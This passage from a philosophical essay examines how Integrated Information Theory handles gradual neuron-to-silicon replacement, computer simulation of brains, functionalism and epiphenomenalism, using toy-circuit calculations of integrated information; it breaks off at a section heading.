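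Schwitzgebel has a different reason to doubt that consciousness requires our particular biology. The observable universe contains about a trillion galaxies, and it would be strange if only Earth had conscious beings, or if conscious beings elsewhere had neurons just like ours. He concludes that consciousness is probably possible in a range of materials, though perhaps not in silicon chips.

Cao's argument helps IIT's defenders less than it helps biological naturalists. If no computer could do the work of human neurons, Shanahan's patient could never exist, and IIT's defenders would not have to explain her mistakes. But Tononi and Koch themselves discuss computers that could, and their theory allows neuromorphic hardware to be conscious because it gives biology as such no special role.

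Suppose engineers built a neuromorphic mind of this kind, and it could talk about its experiences as fluently as Joe. Its parts would have no ion channels or blood supply, and they could be simple enough for a conventional computer to reproduce their responses exactly. The engineers could then move the mind into the computer one part at a time. A biological naturalist could say that the mind had never been conscious. IIT's proponents would have to say that it had been, and that its experience disappeared while it went on describing what it felt.

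## What the theory predicts at each stage of replacement

Replacing a brain with silicon one part at a time produces a series of hybrid systems, each of which in principle has a φs value. Nobody can calculate φs for a brain, so predictions about the patient have to combine published results on toy networks with inferences from the theory's rules. The predictions also depend on what the surgeon installs.

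### A chip in place of each neuron

If each chip keeps its neuron's connections and response probabilities, the transition probability matrix at the grain of whole cells stays the same, and so do φs and Φ at that grain, whether the surgeon has replaced one neuron or all of them. If neurons are also the units of the patient's complex, and the chips can replace them as units, IIT implies that her experience does not change, as Chalmers would also predict.

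Proponents have expressed different degrees of confidence about hardware of this kind. Cerullo reported in 2015 that Tononi and Koch expected an electronic device with connections and dynamics like the brain's to be conscious. In November 2025, Marshall and colleagues wrote that neuromorphic systems remained to be studied. They propose modeling a neuromorphic computer while it simulates a small target system, and they list three possible results. The hardware might have no significant cause-effect structure, a rich one unrelated to the target's, or a rich one that resembles the target's. If a patient's new brain gave the second result, she would be conscious, but her experience might have little to do with what she said.

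These statements are compatible. A device wired part for part like a particular brain is a better candidate for consciousness than a general-purpose neuromorphic machine programmed to imitate one. The surgeon's chips belong to the first kind only if each chip counts as a single unit.

### When a chip counts as one unit

*Intrinsic units* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions for grouping micro units into larger units. Micro units are the finest parts that anyone could manipulate and observe, and each has exactly two states. A larger unit is a group of micro units over one or more time steps, together with a rule that maps their detailed states to one of two overall states, such as firing and silent. As in IIT 4.0, the group must have a higher φs than any smaller system within it, but it does not need a higher φs than the larger systems that contain it. If it did,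 no neuron could be part of a brain-wide complex.

Some chips would fail this test. Chalmers allows a chip to use a look-up table, and in the simplest design a feed-forward circuit picks out the stored answer. The chip as a whole then has a φs of zero, so it cannot score higher than anything inside it. A brain full of such chips would have the right matrix at the grain of whole cells, but the chips would not be genuine units. IIT might therefore imply that one of Chalmers's functional isomorphs has no experience, even though every connection between neurons had survived.

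This is an inference, and the theory's rules may allow a different conclusion. The part of the chip that sends the output could perhaps serve as the unit, with the rest of the chip as background that carries signals to it. Someone would have to do the calculation to find out.

The answer can also depend on the version of the theory. *Intrinsic units* gives the example of a pair of noisy parts, each likely to switch on only when both were on. Mayner and colleagues reanalysed a variant in which each part follows a similar rule with a noise level p. At the original setting of p = 0.05, the pair had a higher φs as one large unit than as two small ones. The revised measure reverses this result, and the large unit has the higher φs only when p is above 0.096. A chip's internal noise could therefore determine whether it counts as one thing or several.

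Suppose the surgeon uses chips that always give the neuron's most likely response. The patient might behave normally, but the transition probability matrix would be different, so the result would not be an exact isomorph. Under the 2025 revision, φs can't exceed the system's intrinsic differentiation, which is the sum of a contribution from each unit. A neuron that enters its specified state nine times in ten contributes −log₂(0.9), or 0.15 ibits, and a perfectly reliable chip contributes nothing. For 1,000 such neurons, this upper limit on φs starts at 152 ibits, falls to 76 when the surgeon is halfway through, and ends at zero.

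At least the ceiling would decline gradually. But reliable transistors do not necessarily make a perfectly reliable unit. Mayner and colleagues point out that a large unit can be somewhat indeterministic because its surroundings fluctuate and because many different internal states count as the same overall state.

### One computer for all the neurons

Shanahan's patient ends up in a stored-program computer, and here there is a published model of the endpoint. Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, compared a small system with a computer that simulates it. The target has four on/off units, P, Q, R and S. The computer has 117 and works like this:

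1. Four data registers hold the current states of the simulated P, Q, R and S.
2. Other registers hold the target's transition probability matrix, which serves as the program.
3. A multiplexer, a circuit that selects among inputs, combines the current state with the program to find the next state.
4. Buffers hold the result until a clock lets the data registers update.

The computer takes eight updates to simulate each step of the target, but it reproduces the target's sequence of states indefinitely.

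The four-unit target is a single complex, with a Φ of 391.25 according to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026). The computer has only the 24 small complexes already described, none with a Φ above 6. In *Only what exists can cause* (2022), an IIT-based defence of free will, the theory's proponents call the computer an aggregate of "dust".

Findlay and colleagues also reprogrammed the computer to simulate a different four-unit system, which followed a simple updating rule called Rule 110. The new system's cause-effect structure was very different from the old one's, but the computer's small structures stayed much the same. Analyzing the computer at coarser grains did not reveal the simulated system's structure either. Marshall and colleagues explain that the computer's genuine units do not line up with the simulated ones, and that its signals pass through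 bottlenecks.

These results show that simulating a system's steps exactly is not enough to reproduce its cause-effect structure. We can conclude less from them about a machine that simulates a brain, because a matrix with a row for every state of billions of neurons would not fit in any computer, and a brain simulator would therefore need a more compact design. Marshall and colleagues argue that the same architecture will still fragment however much it is enlarged, which is plausible if the bottlenecks remain. Findlay and colleagues are more guarded in their abstract, writing that a computer could simulate our behaviour, "possibly even by simulating the neurons in our brain", without replicating our experience.

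### Why sharing circuits matters

Shanahan's operation moves each neuron's work out of the head and assigns the work of many neurons to the same circuits. Under IIT, only the second change should matter much.

Suppose each neuron is replaced by its own chip outside the body, connected to the head by radio. The signals have further to travel, but each neuron still has a separate successor with the right connections. Marshall and colleagues say that the parts of a conscious system need not be close together. If the chips are genuine units and the delays do not disturb the patient's behaviour, this operation threatens her experience no more than putting the chips inside her skull would.

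Next, the surgeon merges the external chips, so that one processor calculates the responses of different neurons in turn. *Intrinsic units* prohibits counting the same causal power twice, so two large units cannot share any of their parts or the background parts that carry their effects. The processor can therefore belong to the successor of at most one neuron. A conventional computer that takes turns simulating billions of neurons cannot supply a separate unit for each of them.

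This is an inference from the rule, but it fits what happened to the 117-unit computer. It also implies that experience is lost when the clerks in Chalmers's story begin to merge, because on IIT the separate units no longer exist after merging, even if their organization does.

### Two ways to replace half of a loop

The loop of two units that copy each other illustrates on a small scale what a replacement has to preserve. If unit A starts on and unit B starts off, they swap states at each step.

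The surgeon first replaces B with a silicon part that copies A just as B did. The matrix is unchanged, so φs is still 2 ibits under the 2023 formula. She then replaces this part with one that switches itself on and off at alternate steps regardless of A's state, replaying the states that B would have gone through. A still copies its partner, and the two units go through the same sequence of states as before. But A no longer affects its partner, so a cut from A to its partner makes no difference, and φs for the pair is zero. The replay part has a φs of 1 ibit by itself, since its next state depends on its present one, and it becomes a single-unit complex.

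| Present state of A and B | Next state if B copies A | Next state if B replays |
|---|---|---|
| on, off | off, on | off, on |
| off, on | on, off | on, off |
| off, off | off, off | off, on |
| on, on | on, on | on, off |

The two versions agree in the first two rows, the only states that occur, and disagree in the others. If someone turned A off while B was off, a B that copies A would stay off, but the replay part would turn on anyway.

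The replay part is therefore not a functional isomorph of B, because Chalmers's definition covers how each part would respond to inputs that it never receives. He can agree with IIT that a brain made of replay parts might have no experience. (Such a brain would also give itself away as soon as anyone asked it an unexpected question.)

### Halfway between copying and replaying

This becomes a gradual replacement if B replays on a randomly chosen fraction r of its steps and copies A on the rest. The pair goes through the same sequence of states whatever r is, because copying and replaying give the same result in the states that occur.

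When r is above zero, the weakest cut is the one from A to B. After this cut, B still enters the right state whenever it replays, and does so half the time when it would have copied, which gives a total probability of (1 + r)/2. The loss on the effect side is therefore 1 − log₂(1 + r). The loss on the cause side is smaller by a factor of 1 + r, because the present state could also have come from one in which A and B matched. The smaller loss counts, so

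$$\varphi_s=\frac{1-\log_2(1+r)}{1+r}$$

The next table compares this score with that of B alone. IIT's proponents have not published these numbers, which come from applying the 2023 formulas to this example.

| Share of steps on which B replays | φs of the pair | φs of B alone | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 0 | A and B |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.004 | A and B |
| 25% | 0.54 | 0.13 | A and B |
| 50% | 0.28 | 0.37 | B |
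| 75% | 0.11 | 0.68 | B |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | B |

The pair's score drops by half as soon as B begins to replay. The original 2 ibits depended on the tie rule, and even the slightest replaying breaks the tie in favour of a cut through one connection, for which the loss is about 1 ibit. φs can also jump without a tie when a cut of a different size becomes the weakest, because φs is the loss before normalization.

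A second sudden change comes when B replays about 45% of the time and the pair and B alone both score about 0.32. The complex contains both units until this point, but just above it B excludes the pair. A therefore goes from being half of a conscious system to being part of none, although neither score jumps.

The highest φs does not jump there either, because the higher of two continuous curves is also continuous. But the set of units with the highest φs changes abruptly, and Φ can change abruptly with it, because Φ is a sum over the subsets of that set.

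(With parts this reliable, the 2025 revision gives zero in every row, since the next state is always certain. The jump in the border does not depend on this, because it also occurs in a noisy network to which Mayner and colleagues applied the revised measure.)

### Whether the patient's experience would fade or vanish

In that network, Mayner and colleagues varied a parameter K that makes six units more or less deterministic. When K is above about 0.775, all six units form one complex. Below that, the network splits into complexes of two units each. Six units have 63 subsets that could each contribute a distinction, while a pair has only three, so a tiny change in noise could remove most of the structure that IIT identifies with the experience.

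An earlier example suggests that a single unit can greatly affect φs. In *System Integrated Information*, Marshall and colleagues built a symmetrical cluster of five units one at a time. φs stayed low for the first four because there was always a weak link, and it rose substantially only when the fifth unit completed the loop of strong connections. Removing one unit would break the loop and bring back the weak link.

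One example varies noise and the other adds units, so neither is a replacement series. A closer test would be to move P, Q, R and S into the 117-unit computer one at a time and calculate the complexes at each stage. Until someone does this, the claim that exclusion could make a patient's experience collapse when a single neuron is replaced remains an inference, though the theory clearly permits it.

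Chalmers would object that any such point is arbitrary and that no known fundamental law makes a magnitude jump when the thing it depends on changes smoothly. Proponents can answer the charge of arbitrariness. *Intrinsic units* says that there is always a "sufficient reason" for a complex to have the borders it has, namely that φs is highest there. If the patient's brain-wide complex breaks up at a particular neuron, it does so because a smaller set now scores higher. Proponents have no such answer to the objection about jumps, since exclusion is the kind of rule that Chalmers says physics lacks. Tononi and Koch accept a jump of this kind when they predict that one experience would suddenly become two as traffic between the hemispheres fell.

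Schwitzgebel had already noticed that exclusion could have abrupt effects. As Cerullo reports his example, a person would immediately lose consciousness if a tiny organism became part of her brain, because the brain and organism together would form a larger conscious system that excluded the brain alone. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the larger system would exclude the brain only if it had the higher φs, and its experience would presumably be very like the one it replaced. Neuron replacement is a worse case because the set that remains conscious can be much smaller than the set it excludes.

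Tononi and Koch's view does not imply that Φ would decrease gradually as the proportion of simulated neurons rose, as Shanahan thought it did. The decline could be gradual for a while and then steep, and it could depend on which neurons the surgeon replaces first. If she starts with a region only loosely connected to the rest, the complex might shrink to the neurons that remain.

A patient in that condition would be quite unlike Joe, who sees pale colours where the original person would see bright ones. IIT identifies an experience with a structure of distinctions and relations, so losing units might remove part of the scene and leave the rest vivid. She might see the right half of the basketball court as clearly as ever, have no experience of the left half, and insist that she could see all of it. Chalmers would find her mistake as hard to believe as Joe's.

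If the complex instead broke into tiny fragments early in the replacement, there might never be a patient who was conscious, rational and badly wrong about her experience. IIT's proponents would then avoid the fading qualia problem, but they would have to accept that replacing one neuron could end a rich experience.

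## Whether cause-effect structure is a kind of functional organization

IIT's proponents reject functionalism, but they calculate everything in the theory from a transition probability matrix, which looks very much like what Chalmers means by functional organization. Chalmers specifies an organization mainly by rules for how each part's next state depends on the previous states of all the parts. The matrix contains the same information, with probabilities in place of fixed rules. If the two are the same thing, IIT is a kind of functionalism. It should then imply, as Chalmers argues, that a replacement that preserves functional organization preserves experience, and the fading qualia argument would not count against it.

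### The case for a functionalist reading

A matrix gives probabilities for overall states, while Chalmers gives a rule for each part, but it is easy to get from one to the other. Albantakis and colleagues assume that each unit's next state depends on the present state of the whole system and not on what the other units do at the same moment. The probability of an overall next state is then a product with one factor per unit:

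$$P(v\mid u)=P(v_1\mid u)\times P(v_2\mid u)\times\cdots\times P(v_n\mid u)$$

Here u is the system's present state, v is its next state, and v₁ to vₙ are the next states of its n units. Each factor is a dependency rule of the kind Chalmers lists. Both descriptions also cover states the system may never enter.

A system's material has no further role in the theory. Albantakis and colleagues also hold that their postulates are jointly sufficient for consciousness, so being made of living cells can't be an extra requirement.

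Chandaria, Shanahan and colleagues treat intrinsic causal structure as a level of functional description. It is the third of their five levels, after behaviour and computation and before two levels that include the organism and its environment. On this scheme, IIT is a functionalist theory but not a computational one.

Farisco, Evers and Changeux (2024), in *Is artificial consciousness achievable?*, call IIT's stance on functionalism "somehow ambiguous", because the theory denies that a digital simulation of a brain would be conscious but allows that a silicon computer with neuron-like parts could be. These verdicts are consistent if consciousness depends on a system's physical layout rather than its material, but this leaves open whether layout is part of functional organization.

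### Three circuits that count eight coins

*On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* describes IIT as "unapologetically structural" and supports this with examples of systems that do the same thing but have different cause-effect structures. The most fully worked-out example is a set of three tollbooth circuits. Each coin moves all three one step through the same cycle of eight overall states. All three begin with their units A, B and C off. The first coin turns on A alone, and the second turns A off and B on. After that, the circuits can differ in which units are on at the same step of the cycle.

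Albantakis and colleagues calculated the cause-effect structure of each circuit just after the first coin. They give the results in ibits, which are bits of information multiplied by a probability.

| Circuit | φs of the three units | Φ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 ibits | 21.01 ibits | One complex with six distinctions and many relations |
| 2 | 2 ibits | 3.64 ibits | One complex with fewer distinctions |
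| 3 | 0 | None for the whole | Two small complexes with low Φ |

Three units have seven subsets that could each contribute a distinction, and circuit 1 has nearly that many distinctions. Circuit 2 is just as hard to cut apart, but its units in combination have fewer causes and effects. In circuit 3, A receives no signals from B or C, so its next state depends only on its present one. The first coin turns A on and the second turns it off, so A must switch at every coin.

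Two smaller counters produce the same count with different wiring. Each has two units, A and B, and returns to its starting state after four coins. In the loop counter, A takes the opposite of B's previous state, and B copies A's previous state. In the one-way counter, A switches at every coin, and B switches only if A was on.

| Coins received | Loop counter: A, B | One-way counter: A, B |
|---|---|---|
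| 0 | off, off | off, off |
| 1 | on, off | on, off |
| 2 | on, on | off, on |
| 3 | off, on | on, on |
| 4 | off, off | off, off |

Under the 2023 formulas, the loop counter has a φs of 2 ibits when a coin arrives, by the same calculation as for two units that copy each other. The one-way counter has a φs of zero because B sends nothing to A, and it splits into two single-unit complexes with 1 ibit each.

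Whether these two counters share a functional organization depends on how finely they are described. They are identical if each is treated as a single component with four states, but different if each is treated as two components with two states each. Chalmers requires a description fine enough to determine how a system is disposed to behave, and for a coin counter, the single-component description is enough. Taken literally, his condition would make the counters isomorphs, so if either had any experience, the other would have the same one. IIT denies this.

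But Chalmers can't want such a coarse grain for people. If a brain were described as one component with an enormous number of states, his principle would imply that anything that stepped through matching states had the same experiences, however it worked inside. At the level of neurons, which he uses in practice, the organization includes how the parts affect one another. The tollbooth circuits are therefore good counterexamples to the view that behaviour, or even the sequence of overall states, determines what a system experiences, but they don't count against Chalmers's principle as he applies it to neurons.

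### What makes something a part

Chalmers needed a theory of when a physical system really has a given organization, because the philosopher Hilary Putnam had argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a finite list of states and rules for moving between them. Putnam reasoned that someone can always label the system's successive states to match the automaton's. If so, a rock implements whatever computation a brain does.

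Chalmers replied in two articles, *On Implementing a Computation* (1994) and *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996). He requires the labels to stay correct for states and inputs that don't occur, which rules out labels that fit only one recorded history. He also uses automata whose overall state is a list of the states of several parts, and he usually assigns each part to its own region of the physical system.

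The one-way counter shows why the separate regions matter. Let D be a variable that is on when exactly one of A and B is on. Whatever state the counter starts in, at each coin D takes the opposite of B's previous state and B copies D's previous state. These are the loop counter's rules, so the one-way counter would have both organizations if a mapping only had to preserve the dependencies. The requirement of separate regions rules this out, because D depends on both A and B and so has no region of its own. Changing B without changing D would require flipping both physical units.

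IIT also excludes D, because under IIT larger units are non-overlapping groups of smaller ones. So IIT and Chalmers both require real parts, but they have different standards for them. Chalmers accepts that one system can have many real organizations at once, at different grains. Under IIT, only the grain with the highest φs counts for a given complex, and each unit must be more integrated than anything inside it. Albantakis and colleagues say that without this requirement on units it would be possible to "make something out of nothing".

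IIT is still functionalist in the sense that it satisfies a version of organizational invariance at the finest possible grain. A complete matrix for the smallest units determines which groups of them form larger units, which sets are complexes, and what structure each complex has. Two worlds with the same complete matrix would therefore contain the same experiences, whatever they were made of.

Calling IIT a very fine-grained functionalism doesn't protect it from the replacement argument, because the surgeons don't preserve organization at that grain. A chip that responds exactly as a neuron did will have quite different parts inside it, so the first replacement changes the complete matrix. The organization at the level of neurons and the patient's behaviour still stay the same, which is all Chalmers needs to describe Joe, and Joe's mistakes are no more believable if IIT is classed as a functionalism.

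### Chalmers's question about ordinary computers

In July 2024, Chalmers asked on the social network X why IIT should imply that von Neumann machines, or stored-program computers, are not conscious. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, set out his reasoning:

1. IIT describes causal structure using probabilistic automata, whose states change with fixed probabilities, and some of these automata have a positive Φ.
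2. A stored-program computer can implement those automata.
3. IIT tells us to examine a system at every level of abstraction and keep the level with the highest score.
4. So that search ought to find the automaton that the computer is implementing.

This is a good question, because it uses the theory's own procedure against its verdict.

Campero and colleagues answer that Φ is low at every level, since even the virtual automaton works through underlying components such as a serial processor. This can't be the whole answer, because neurons also act on each other through intermediaries, such as nerve fibres and synapses, and nobody thinks this disqualifies them. The difference is that each fibre serves its own neuron, whereas one processor serves all the automaton's units. The four-unit system that Findlay and colleagues simulated also has a high Φ when calculated from its own matrix, so it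 isn't quite right to say that the automaton has a low Φ. However, IIT's rules forbid assigning that matrix to the computer.

A brain simulation might store the state of each neuron in its own place in memory. Changing the entry for one neuron would later change the entries for the neurons it connects to, just as those neurons would have changed in the brain. For Chalmers, this is enough for the entries to count as parts related to one another as the neurons are. He thinks a single clerk who keeps records on paper could also preserve the organization, because the records depend on one another in the same way.

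IIT's proponents can accept all these counterfactuals but deny that the entries are units with causal power of their own. An entry has no effect until the processor reads it, and the same processor reads all the others. *Intrinsic units* forbids counting the same causal power twice, so the processor's power can't belong to billions of simulated neurons at once.

IIT's proponents think of the processor as being like a postman who takes over the games of twenty people playing chess by post. He opens every letter, works out what each player would have done and writes the reply. The games go on as before, but only one person is playing. If he only delivered the letters, each player would still decide their own moves. Chalmers would reply that the players' organization still exists in the letters and in the way each depends on earlier ones.

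He could also point out that the memory entries pass IIT's basic test for physical existence, because each one affects others and is affected in turn over a full cycle of the simulation. Only IIT's further rules about units exclude them. Those rules make sense if experience is a sort of power a thing has, because without them a few circuits could supply enough power for a billion units. But if experience depends on a pattern, there is no obvious reason why one circuit can't take part in many dependencies, just as one road can be part of many routes. The dispute over stored-program computers therefore depends on whether parts may share the circuits they act through.

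Under IIT, whether a system is conscious has little to do with whether its hardware is digital. The tollbooth circuits are digital, and under IIT 4.0 the first of them is a conscious whole, if only minimally so. Campero and colleagues' classification of IIT among the objections that make digital consciousness strictly impossible is therefore too strong.

### Intrinsic computational functionalism

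In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Ma and Kanai (2026) try to combine IIT's demand for intrinsic structure with the idea that consciousness is a matter of computation. They concede to critics such as Searle that an observer could read the same changing voltage as Beethoven's Fifth Symphony or as stock-market prices. But they argue that the voltage affects the next part of the circuit in the same way however an observer reads it.

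They place two conditions on any computational property that could matter for consciousness. The system must have the property regardless of how anyone labels its states, and the property must lie in variables that constrain one another in ways that interventions would reveal. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so they don't determine which systems are conscious. Ma and Kanai accept organizational invariance but add that the system's own dynamics must determine the relevant grain. This addresses the weakness the coin counters expose in Chalmers's wording, but the right grain is still unspecified.

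In a companion article, Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, apply the view to simulated brains. They use a system with two on/off variables, x and y, and an input u:

$$x_{t+1}=y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=x_t\oplus u_t$$

The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or". When u is off, each variable copies the other. When u is on, y takes the opposite of x instead, and the pair steps through four states much like the loop counter. A second system realizes the same organization only if it also responds the same way when someone sets x or y directly. A table of stored outputs fails this test because nothing in it corresponds to y. Two physical registers pass, and Kanai and Ma allow these to be flip-flops (simple storage circuits) or memory cells controlled by a clock.

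IIT's proponents could also accept the pair if each register acted directly on the other, but they would object if a shared processor read and rewrote both. Kanai and Ma take no position on that case. They write that whether a stored-program computer realizes the relevant organization depends on how its hardware and virtual system are organized.

They have two criticisms of how IIT reaches its more definite answer. One is that the choice to start from the computer's hardware elements is imposed from outside the system, whose true units might be mixtures of hardware variables. This is partly unfair, since Findlay and colleagues also looked for larger units and found none that matched the simulated ones. But units need not be groups of elements, and IIT does not allow for mixtures.

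Allowing mixtures would change the theory substantially. D is a mixture, and describing the one-way counter in terms of D and B raises its φs from 0 to 2 ibits. If the search for the highest φs included such descriptions, at least some systems whose units are connected in only one direction would count as conscious wholes. IIT's proponents would lose one of their clearest results, and with it much of the contrast between the tollbooth circuits.

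The other criticism concerns exclusion, the rule that only one grain of a system can support experience. Kanai and Ma don't assume this rule. On their view, a simulated brain might have experiences at its own coarse grain whether or not the transistors underneath form tiny conscious systems. They argue that the case against simulated consciousness depends on exclusion, not that exclusion is false. They are right about this, but giving up exclusion would not be enough to satisfy IIT's other rules. The simulated neurons would still share circuits and have to qualify as irreducible units.

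Intrinsic computational functionalism gives roughly Chalmers's answer for a patient whose neurons are replaced by separate chips. Kanai and Ma cite his fading and dancing arguments with approval and say that differences below the relevant grain should not count. If that grain is the level of neurons, a chip that uses a look-up table would not affect the patient's consciousness, whereas IIT might not count the chip as a unit. Intrinsic computational functionalism does not settle the case of Shanahan's patient, who ends up in an external computer, until someone works out which grain matters and whether the computer has the right structure at that grain.

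Kanai and Ma also consider replacements that are only approximate. They assume that small changes in organization produce at most proportionately small changes in experience:

$$d_Q\le L\,d_K$$

Here d_K is the distance between the organizations of two systems, d_Q is the distance between their experiences, and L is a constant. If a chip preserves the relevant organization exactly, d_K is zero and the experience does not change. If the chip alters the organization very slightly and L is not enormous, the experience can change only slightly, so no single chip could end a rich experience.

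The inequality does not exclude fading, because many small losses could add up to a complete one. It is also an assumption, much like Chalmers's claim that fundamental laws contain no jumps, so this view rules out sudden loss of experience by assuming that it cannot happen. IIT's proponents have to reject the inequality wherever a tiny change could break up a complex.

### Functionalism with requirements on layout

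A functionalist could instead agree with IIT that layout matters without adopting its measure. Campero and colleagues note that serial and parallel machines can compute the same functions, but not by the same methods. Someone might therefore hold that consciousness requires many parts working at the same time. This conflicts with some definitions of computational functionalism, which treat algorithms as independent of the machine's architecture, but Campero and colleagues think it is consistent with the spirit of computational functionalism.

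On such a view, the patient would keep her experience with one chip per neuron and lose it if a single serial processor took over. IIT's proponents want the same verdicts, but this view reaches them without φs or exclusion. It also faces the same difficulty as IIT, because if the surgeon merged the chips a few at a time, the patient's experience would have to fade or vanish along the way while she went on talking as before. The replacement argument therefore challenges anyone who makes experience depend on layout in this way, including some functionalists.

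Chandaria and colleagues propose dividing one's confidence among the levels, assessing the evidence at each, and taking a weighted average. Suppose someone is 50% confident that the right computation is what matters, 30% that intrinsic causal structure is, and 20% that consciousness depends on the living organism in a way that no replacement could preserve. They should be 80% confident that the patient is conscious if her chips preserve both the computation and the causal structure, and 50% confident if one conventional computer preserves only the computation. She would say the same things in both cases, so her reports could not justify the difference.

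## Whether experience, on this theory, causes what people say about it

If a patient's reports would stay the same after her experience had gone, perhaps her experience never helped cause them. Philosophers call the view that experience has no effects epiphenomenalism. It is hard to believe, since it implies that nobody has ever complained of a headache because it hurt. IIT's proponents reject this view, but some critics' arguments suggest that the theory implies it.

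### A machine that measures its own Φ

Shanahan starts from the premise that a claim to be conscious is legitimate only if the speaker's consciousness helps to cause it. According to IIT, people are conscious because their brains have a high Φ, so the high Φ would have to help cause the claim. Shanahan can imagine a system that meets this requirement by calculating the Φ of any system it examines, including itself. If it is made of neurons, it calculates a high value for itself and can truthfully report that it is conscious. If engineers rebuild it from digital parts that do the same calculation, it gets a low value and reports that it is not conscious, which is also true according to IIT.

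People say "I am conscious" without first scanning their brains and calculating Φ. Shanahan concludes that Tononi and his digital twin make the same claims because of "isomorphic chains of cause and effect", and that Φ, which is high in Tononi and negligible in the twin, plays no part in either chain.

Shanahan claims that consciousness must help to cause the report, then asks how a brain could have access to the fact that its Φ is high. This asks for more than his requirement does. An integrated brain might produce speech because of how it is integrated, without measuring its own integration, just as a heavy box can break a shelf without anything in the shelf measuring the box's weight.

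Chalmers (2018), in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, makes a similar demand without appealing to access. The meta-problem is to explain why people judge that they are conscious and why they find this so puzzling. Chalmers argues that if a theory identifies a mechanism as the basis of consciousness, that mechanism should play a central role in producing these judgments, since it would be very strange if it had little to do with them.

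He gives two reasons for doubting that integrated information plays this role. A simulation with no integrated information would have the same intuitions about consciousness as the original, so a single computational explanation seems to cover both. It is also unclear why strongly integrated senses should make a system more likely to talk about consciousness than weakly integrated ones.

Chalmers does not regard this as a refutation, and he thinks most theories of consciousness have some trouble with the meta-problem. Global workspace theory can begin to answer it, since people plausibly report only information that is widely available in the brain, but this does not explain why they find experience puzzling. His own organizational invariance does well on this test, because functional organization helps produce what people say. But the test concerns the "basis" of consciousness, a word Chalmers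 chose partly to leave open what experience itself does. If experience merely accompanies the right organization by a law of nature, as his nonreductive functionalism allows, it could have as little effect on what people say as critics think it has under IIT.

### The number, the neurons and the difference they make

The claim that experience has no effect on what people say under IIT could mean that the number Φ does not cause speech, that the complex does not cause speech, or that people would have spoken the same way without experience. The replacement case has different implications for each claim.

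Nobody needs to defend the claim that the number Φ causes what people say about their experience, because Φ only measures the structure that IIT identifies with experience. Similarly, the lorries on a bridge can make it collapse, but the figure for their total weight only describes them.

The neurons in the complex affect what the person says. The replacement case gives no reason to doubt this, because what a computer does after the operation has no bearing on what the neurons did before it. Similarly, the mains supply powers a hospital's lights even if a generator would keep them on during a power cut.

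The replacement case does threaten the claim that people would have spoken differently without experience. Whether they would have depends on how they lose it. Suppose two units, A and B, form a loop in which each copies the other's previous state, and someone connects a lamp that lights whenever A is on. If A starts on and B starts off, the lamp lights at every second step.

| Change to the loop | φs of the pair | The lamp |
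|---|---|---|
| None | 2 ibits | Lights at every second step |
| Noise replaces the signals from A to B | 0 | Lights at random |
| B replays its old states regardless of A | 0 | Lights at every second step |

Ordinary brains have no device that replays or simulates what they would have done. If an anaesthetic or a stroke broke up Tononi's complex, he would stop talking about his experience. His words would stay the same only if a surgeon had done the very difficult work of installing something else that produced them.

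The loop also partly answers a doubt that Chalmers raises in a footnote. He considers the reply that high Φ might cause reports in the systems that have it, even if other systems can produce the same reports without it, and finds it "far from obvious" how it would do so. But a system with a high φs depends on its internal connections for its power over its own states. If those states control what a person says, breaking the connections will usually change her words. Integration therefore has a causal role, but a very general one, since it would play the same role if the states controlled a lamp instead of speech about consciousness.

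A critic can still object that the cause might be integrated without its integration contributing to the effect. If someone puts a euro coin minted in Finland into a vending machine, the coin makes the chocolate drop, but its being Finnish is irrelevant because any euro coin would have worked. Perhaps the brain likewise produces speech only because of the pattern of responses it shares with the computer.

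### "I exist and cause—not my neurons"

In *Only what exists can cause*, Tononi, Koch and four colleagues argue that experience is the true cause of willed actions. They are responding to a familiar argument associated with the philosopher Jaegwon Kim. Physical events in the brain are enough to produce the next physical events, and eventually the movement of a hand or a tongue, so nothing is left for a decision to do. Tononi and his colleagues turn this argument around:

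1. An experience is identical to the cause-effect structure of a complex.
2. A set of units can support only one entity that exists for itself, because otherwise the same causal power would count twice.
3. While a person is conscious, the neurons in her complex therefore do not also exist as entities in their own right.
4. Only what exists for itself can properly cause anything.
5. So the person causes her willed actions, and her neurons do not.

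They add that predicting an event is different from causing it. If someone sets off two identical rows of dominoes at the same moment, the fall of a domino in one row predicts the next fall in both rows but causes it only in its own. Similarly, a precise simulation of someone's neurons could predict her choices, perhaps before she made them, without causing them.

Tononi and his colleagues would find out where an action comes from by tracing its causes backwards, using a measure similar to φ. If a woman raises her hand to ask a question, they expect to trace the movement to the complex in the back of her cortex. They expect to trace it to scattered tiny systems if a burst of activity in her spinal cord raises her hand during dreamless sleep. They propose an experiment with four kinds of hand movement: a reflex, a twitch set off by a magnetic pulse to the motor cortex, a movement made whenever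 the subject feels the urge, and a movement that chooses which charity will receive a donation. Only the last two should begin in the main complex, and the choice of charity should begin in a larger part of the complex's structure.

If IIT is correct, it has a good answer to the charge of epiphenomenalism. Experience is the causal structure of the complex, and the complex helps to produce speech, so experience helps to produce speech. The argument depends mostly on the first premise. Someone could accept that premise and still think that neurons cause things too, much as one can say that a crowd broke down a door without denying that the people in it pushed.

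The fourth step has an implausible consequence. If a rock rolls down a hill into an empty car, the rock does not, properly speaking, cause the damage, because neither the rock nor the car exists for itself. Tononi and his colleagues accept this and call the rock an "extrinsic" cause, meaning a cause relative to a conscious observer. They describe a computer's operations in the same way, as "dust causing dust". But most people mean extrinsic causes when they talk about causes, and in this sense the computer causes the replaced patient to say that her head hurts.

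The reply also does not answer the objection about the Finnish coin. *Only what exists can cause* accepts that someone with a good enough model could predict what a brain will do from each unit's inputs and mechanism, "without even bothering to unfold what exists and causes". A simulation therefore copies the rules that determine which word comes next. Tononi and his colleagues treat experience as a cause, but they have not shown that anything about what a person says depends on the features that her brain has and the computer lacks. Their experiment would not show this either, since a functionalist also expects a considered choice to begin in a different part of the nervous system from a reflex.

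### Losing consciousness because of someone else's vote

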